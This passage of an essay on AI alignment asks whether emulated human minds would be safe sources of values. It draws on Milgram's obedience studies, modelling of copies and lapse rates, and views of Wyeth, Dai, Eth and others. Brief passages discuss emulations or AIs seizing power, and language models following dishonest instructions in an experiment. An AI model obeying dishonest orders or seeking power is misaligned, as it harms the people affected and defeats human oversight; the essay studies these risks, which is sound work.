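None of the experiments covered so far isolated anyone for long, so what follows is guesswork. An emulated person might lose her body, her family and all her friends. Unlike Buchmann, she would have no other job to go to, and perhaps nobody else to talk to. I expect this isolation would make orders and peer pressure harder for her to resist.

A language model presumably doesn't get lonely, but its operators can control everything it reads. *Bad company corrupts good morals* (2026) investigates whether long exposure to negative stories gradually changes a model's moral reasoning, and *Echoes of Deeds* summarises work of this kind as showing that it can. Something similar might happen to an emulated person who worked on one project and had contact only with the people running it. Operators could reduce the risk by giving her company and outside contact, or by restoring her from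 an earlier state, though restoring her would also erase anything good she had learned since.

### A thousand copies of one mind

Milgram's 65% is the obedience rate across a group of different people. If 1,000 strangers went through his first version of the experiment, about 650 would obey, give or take 30, and the rest would refuse. Now suppose operators made 1,000 copies of one participant from the same saved state and showed them all exactly the same things. Every copy would do the same, provided nothing random entered the computation. If we knew nothing else about the participant, there would be a 65% chance that all 1,000 would obey and a 35% chance that none would.

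Real copies would see slightly different things, so they would fall somewhere between these extremes. If $p$ is the average obedience rate and $\rho$ is the correlation between what any two of the $N$ copies do, the standard deviation of the number who obey is

$$SD = \sqrt{N\,p\,(1-p)\,\left[1 + (N-1)\rho\right]}$$

For 1,000 strangers acting independently ($\rho = 0$), this gives about 15. For perfectly matched copies ($\rho = 1$), it gives 477. Even a correlation of 0.2 gives 214, so the number who obeyed could easily be 450 or 850. Copies of one mind in nearly the same situation should be much more correlated than that, so either most would obey or most would refuse.

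Milgram's participants rarely gave the maximum shock once two fellow teachers had refused. A mixed group has this protection, but among matched copies there might be nobody to refuse first. Copies are easier to test, though, because a single trial is strong evidence of how the rest would act in the same situation, provided the trial includes whoever will be around them in practice.

### A small chance taken many times

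Now suppose that the bookkeeper is very reliable and has only a 0.1% chance of a serious lapse in any one decision. If the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one lapse in 1,000 decisions is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

After 3,000 decisions it is about 95%. A person who makes one weighty decision a day would need almost three years to make 1,000, but a copy running a thousand times faster could make that many in a day.

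To keep the chance of any lapse in 1,000 decisions below 1%, the lapse rate would have to be about one in 100,000. Operators who wanted to be 95% sure of that would need roughly 300,000 independent test decisions without a lapse. No human candidate could sit through that many, although a copy restored from a saved state perhaps could. The tests would also have to resemble the decisions the copy will face, which is hard to arrange if those involve power that nobody has ever had.

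The weakest assumption in this calculation, particularly for copies, is that lapses are independent. The bookkeeper might lapse only in one rare kind of situation, but always lapse there. If 1,000 copies all faced the same situation at once, the chance of any lapse would be 0.1% instead of 63%, but if one copy lapsed, all 1,000 would. The expected number of lapses is one in both cases. If lapses were independent, there would be two or fewer about 92% of the time, and operators might be able to step in after the first.

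## Can a person who fails under pressure still be a fit source of values?

Many of Milgram's participants objected to the experimenter, sweated and trembled, and almost nobody went to the highest voltage when free to choose. Perhaps their values were sound and only their conduct failed. This is the main reply to the argument against an ordinary template, and it denies premise 3, that a mind is not a safe source of goals if it would do serious wrong under the pressures it is going to face. An AI that shared a participant's concern for the learner, but not his dread of defying someone to his face, might never press the switch.

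A man who says the learner is in pain and then presses the switch does care about the learner. But an AI's goals also need the right weights. Suppose a participant gives weight $L$ to sparing the learner another shock and weight $E$ to not letting the experimenter down, and that the experimenter's presence multiplies the second weight by a distorting factor $k$. He presses the switch when

$$kE > L$$

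If $k = 1$, pressing means that he cares more about the experimenter than about the learner, which is a fault in his values. If $k = 10$, he could care five times as much about the learner and still press. An observer couldn't tell these two cases apart. The version in which the experimenter left the room doesn't distinguish them either, because participants may have stopped because the distortion was gone or because no one was there to disappoint.

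Everitt and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that a machine can't learn anything about what a person wants from what he does unless it makes assumptions about how he is irrational. They add that people may find it easier to state their preferences correctly than to act rationally, which is a reason to learn from their judgements instead of their actions. The experiment on power supports this, because leaders often made selfish choices that almost none of the students had endorsed beforehand. A system trained on the students' votes would have learned a better standard than one trained on the leaders' decisions.

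### One participant, asked three times

Pressure can change judgements too. Suppose researchers ask a postal clerk in Milgram's experiment whether the shocks should continue, once before his session, once during it and once after.

| When | His answer | Reason to trust it | Reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The day before | Stop when the learner asks | Nobody is pressing him | He hasn't heard the learner, and a noble answer costs him nothing |
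| At 300 volts | Finish the experiment | He has heard the learner's distress | The experimenter is watching, and stopping would mean admitting that the earlier shocks were wrong |
| The day after | Either "I should have stopped" or "It was right to finish" | He is calm and has been through it | He has something to excuse, and knows the learner was unharmed |

The clerk is invented, but people who only read about the experiment did expect that they would stop early, and many participants said afterwards that they were glad they had taken part.

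If a developer trains an AI on the answer the clerk gives most often, the clerk's answer the day after determines what the AI learns. It learns to stop, by two answers to one, if he regrets what he did, and to continue if he excuses it.

Using only his calm answers would exclude the one he gave at 300 volts, but the other two may still disagree. Asking him to choose between them doesn't help much, because he would be choosing as the person he is now. A reader raises a similar problem in the comments on Wyeth's *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025), a post that defends emulation as a route to safe AI. Wyeth says that people usually endorse the way their values change. The reader reasonably doubts this, guessing that about 70% of this endorsement is just people valuing what they now value, 20% is self-justification, and only 10% is for changes that the earlier self would have approved.

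Calm judgement isn't always a better guide than feeling. Most of the policemen who refused to shoot at Józefów pleaded weakness, perhaps to spare their comrades' feelings. A developer who believed them and dismissed their revulsion as weakness would have taught an AI that the shooting was acceptable. In the Stanford prison experiment, the warden had a reasoned case for harshness, and the reluctant guard did better by not acting on it.

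Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, thinks that solving such problems takes a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of how to do philosophy. People would need an account of the right way to reflect on values that is convincing enough for everyone to accept. Wyeth is less troubled, but he also doubts that one person's values always settle into a single stable set, and guesses that the outcome depends on the person's environment. If so, situational pressure can affect the values themselves, and there may be no single set of considered values for a developer to find.

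### Copying the whole person

Engineers who emulated the clerk wouldn't have to choose among his answers, but they would copy his weakness along with his values. The copy would say beforehand that the shocks should stop, and then give them. The date of the scan would still matter. A scan from the day before the test would produce someone who had never failed it, while a scan from a year later might produce someone who had learned from failing, or who had become good at excusing it.

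Developers might try to edit the weakness out, but Salamon warns that brains "can become inhuman fast" once people start editing them. In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, Eth (2017) expects safety to follow a J-shaped curve as AI designs become more like the human brain. Safety falls at first, because brain-like systems are messy and hard to align with chosen values, and rises only when the likeness is close enough to bring human values with it. Editing a copy could therefore make it less safe by making it less like a human brain. The weakness may also be hard to separate from good qualities, since more agreeable and conscientious people gave stronger shocks on the French game show.

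Emulation does offer a way to use hindsight before acting. Wyeth suggests running a person's emulation for about twenty seconds to predict which steps in their reasoning they would soon regret. Before pressing the switch, the clerk could then learn that he would soon be ashamed of having done so. He would get no warning if he was going to excuse his action instead of regretting it. Wyeth also accepts that making regret a reliable target would take work.

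A system that learns from the clerk without scanning his whole brain could have the same fault. Wyeth proposes training a program to predict a person's actions with the help of recordings from the brain and body. As training went on, the program would be given older recordings, so that it had to predict each choice instead of detecting one already made. A program that did this well would predict that the clerk presses the switch. A developer could train it on the clerk's judgements instead, but Wyeth thinks a person's values are perhaps as complex as the mind itself, so that knowing them exactly more or less requires running the mind. If Wyeth is right, nobody can extract the clerk's values perfectly without taking the rest of his mind too.

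### Why some writers trust a decent human

Eth argues that programmers building an AI from scratch would have to specify values such as fairness in a form the AI understood, whereas an emulation would already have as much compassion as the original person. Psychologists and psychiatrists could also screen the emulation for antisocial tendencies. He also thinks a bad emulation would be less dangerous than a bad AI built from scratch, because seven billion people already have human-level intelligence and none of them has taken over the world.

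Screening for antisocial tendencies might exclude a cruel person, but it would miss most of the people who obeyed in Milgram's experiments, because they were not antisocial. Eth also expects the first emulated people to be more ethical than average, since most people would rather see someone better than themselves uploaded than someone worse. He concedes that this may not last, because if emulations became cheap labour, employers would choose the most profitable ones.

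In *First human upload as AI Nanny*, Turchin proposes that an emulated person run a limited AI that watches the world and stops anyone from building a dangerous superintelligence. He recognises that people abuse power, that their moods change, and that an emulation might feel like a prisoner or a slave. He answers that "bad behavior is not default mode for humans", and that testing and simpler AI systems around the emulation could correct its faults. An emulation also wouldn't kill everyone when first switched on, so its builders would have time to fix problems as they appeared.

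That last advantage is real. The claim about default behaviour is weaker, because people rarely hurt a stranger by choice but often do so under orders. Turchin's nanny would have power over everyone and might take orders from a government, so it could normally be working under the conditions in which people behave worst. Turchin also says that an emulation couldn't hide its thoughts, because researchers could read its inner speech. That would help against deliberate deceit, but people often don't know what is influencing them. Listeners in the seizure experiment denied that the presence of others had affected them, and their inner speech might have contained the same denial.

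Both sides appeal to humanity's record. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines a future in which scientists prepare to emulate a human brain, and some people are reassured by humanity's "mostly non-catastrophic track record of aligning human brains to human values". In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad think humanity's moral record suggests that aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one.

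The reassuring record comes mostly from people with limited power, whom others could resist. *Human safety problem*, a page on a personal wiki, quotes Dai's advice to think of a human as "a really badly designed AI" that has passed certain tests on a very narrow range of inputs. Dai expects human values to be fragile when circumstances change, much as AI systems can fail on data unlike their training data. Milgram's results support him, because most participants had presumably never hurt a stranger on command before. But about a third of those in the best-known versions refused, so some people's values are less fragile than others'.

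### Wyeth's exchange with Dai

Wyeth is confident that a typical emulation would care at least a little about the person it came from. He thinks some people's emulations, though not everyone's, could be almost perfectly loyal to them. He accepts that an emulation's values would tend to drift over time and that torture could turn almost any emulation against its original, but he thinks torture is unlikely if people plan sensibly.

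These claims are about how a copy relates to its original. Wyeth says he doesn't believe in "human values", only in aligning an AI with one person at a time. If the original would obey Milgram's experimenter, a copy that did the same would be perfectly aligned by this definition, even though it would be willing to hurt the learner.

Another reader makes the related objection that some people are so badly aligned with everyone else that a faithful copy of them would be dangerous. His examples are a charming chief executive who seemed to place no moral value on other people, and his own religious ancestors, who were otherwise decent but wanted communities where nobody was allowed to disagree. Wyeth replies that this is a much smaller risk than unaligned AI. Once the technology has been well tested, he wants emulations of more than ten people, and eventually perhaps of everyone, so that the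 decent ones can enforce norms together, as people do now.

A mixed group has the advantage that somebody may refuse first, but the other decent members also have to act. The milder guards at Stanford never restrained the harsh ones, and most of the policemen at Józefów kept shooting even after others had asked to stop.

Dai asks Wyeth what happens if some emulated people never work out what they ought to want. Wyeth doesn't see why this would ruin the plan, since it is already true of many people. Dai answers that he is scared of people doing terrible things with the resources of entire stars or galaxies, or wasting most of the future's potential. Wyeth shares the first fear. He admits that humanity has a poor record of preventing suffering, since it has factory farms despite its laws against animal cruelty. He would rely on careful selection and regulation. He worries less about wasting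 10% or 20% of the future's potential, because his first aim is to stop AI from killing everyone.

Dai and Wyeth disagree less about emulation itself than this suggests. Dai calls uploading carefully selected people "somewhat ok", though a lot scarier than his own plan because power corrupts. His plan is to pause AI development until philosophers understand how to reason about values, then build an assistant that excels at philosophy. Wyeth would welcome a long pause but doubts that governments could maintain one as computing gets cheaper. Much of their dispute is about how long humanity can safely wait. There is little reason to risk relying on an ordinary person if humanity has decades, but that risk may be better than the alternatives if it has only a few years.

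*Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) calls for a thorough process for choosing the first people to emulate. Wyeth would choose for philosophical competence, but Dai objects that many people would reject the result as unrepresentative, for instance because skilled philosophers are more likely to be atheists. *Uploading Brain into Computer* also asks whether an emulation would have to honour a contract that only the original person signed. Similarly, in the clerk's case, someone would have to decide whether the earlier consent or the later objection represents the person.

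### People who are not aligned with one another

Roger Dearnaley's *3. Uploading* argues that having human values does not make a person aligned with them, because having human desires is different from wanting other people's desires met. He points out that societies would never have needed locks or police if people were aligned with one another. An aligned agent, in his sense, has no selfish desires and wants only what is best for the people it serves. He compares it to an angel and says that not even good parents meet that standard.

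Dearnaley would therefore reject the participants who defied Milgram as readily as the ones who obeyed. He also raises a danger that the defence of the clerk's values can't address. He thinks even a very moral person with superhuman abilities might become an autocrat who manages everyone else's life. Such a person would be acting on her values, without any pressure to violate them, and nobody could stop her.

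Everitt and colleagues report a milder objection, which they attribute to Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. An emulation may be less moral than the original person because its environment and abilities will be so different. This is close to the situationist argument, and it applies even if the original person is admirable and the copy is exact. But Everitt and colleagues leave open whether work on other designs will ever produce mathematical guarantees that deserve more trust than an emulation does.

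### A temporary helper

Salamon argues that a world with emulations wouldn't be stable, because emulated researchers could design a more powerful AI faster than biological ones could. It would give way either to that AI or to a lasting halt in research. She asks whether emulations would make a good outcome more likely than it would be without them. Neither she nor Shulman proposes leaving an emulated person in control of the world.

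Eth defends emulation on similar grounds and answers an objection of Bostrom's, that developing emulations first means going through two dangerous transitions instead of one. Suppose the arrival of emulations brings a probability $a$ of catastrophe, and the later arrival of a more powerful AI brings a probability $b$ without emulations and $b'$ with their help. Emulations improve the odds if

$$(1-a)(1-b') > 1-b$$

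With made-up figures of 5% for $a$ and 40% for $b$, the emulations would have to bring the second risk below about 37% to improve the chance of avoiding both catastrophes. At 30%, that chance would be 66.5%, compared with 60% without emulations. At 38%, it would be 59%. Situational pressure could raise both risks. Emulated researchers who gave in to bad orders could cause a catastrophe themselves, or do the safety work badly because a director wanted it finished.

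Research towards emulation might first produce a more dangerous AI, one that only loosely resembles a brain. Salamon and Eth both note that progress towards emulation would speed up work on this kind of AI, which Eth, like Bostrom, considers the most dangerous.

### Compared with what?

These writers often reach different conclusions because they compare a copied person with different things. The last column applies each comparison to a copy of someone who would have obeyed Milgram's experimenter.

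| Whose comparison | What they compare the copy with | How the obedient person does |
|---|---|---|
| Dearnaley | A perfectly selfless agent | Fails, as everyone would |
| The optimists in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* | People in general | Passes, since many ordinary people obeyed |
| Everitt and colleagues | The same person before copying | May do worse than the original |
| Eth, Turchin and Wyeth | The AI that others would otherwise build | May still be the safer choice |
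| Salamon and Shulman | A future without emulations | Passes if the copy improves the odds at the next step |
| Dai | What people might build after a long pause | Too risky if there is time to wait |

The average person is the least useful standard here, because they have never had power over everyone. Dearnaley's standard is appropriate if the copy will have absolute power and nobody will be able to correct it. If the choice is between two flawed options, the right comparison is the AI that would otherwise be built, but that requires knowing how bad that AI would be. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that systems with alien motives might be reliable enough, just as image classifiers can be useful without seeing as people do. But it also says that relying on such motives to stop an AI smarter than humans from seeking power is extremely dangerous.

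The alternative to emulating a person has also changed since Eth and Turchin wrote. Eth had in mind an AI built from scratch, with human values only if programmers managed to put them in. Today's leading systems learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they may have picked up some human values and weaknesses. In the die-roll experiment, people refused dishonest instructions far more often than language models from 2024 or earlier did. That result favours using a person, but an emulated person could face much more pressure than the people in the experiment did.
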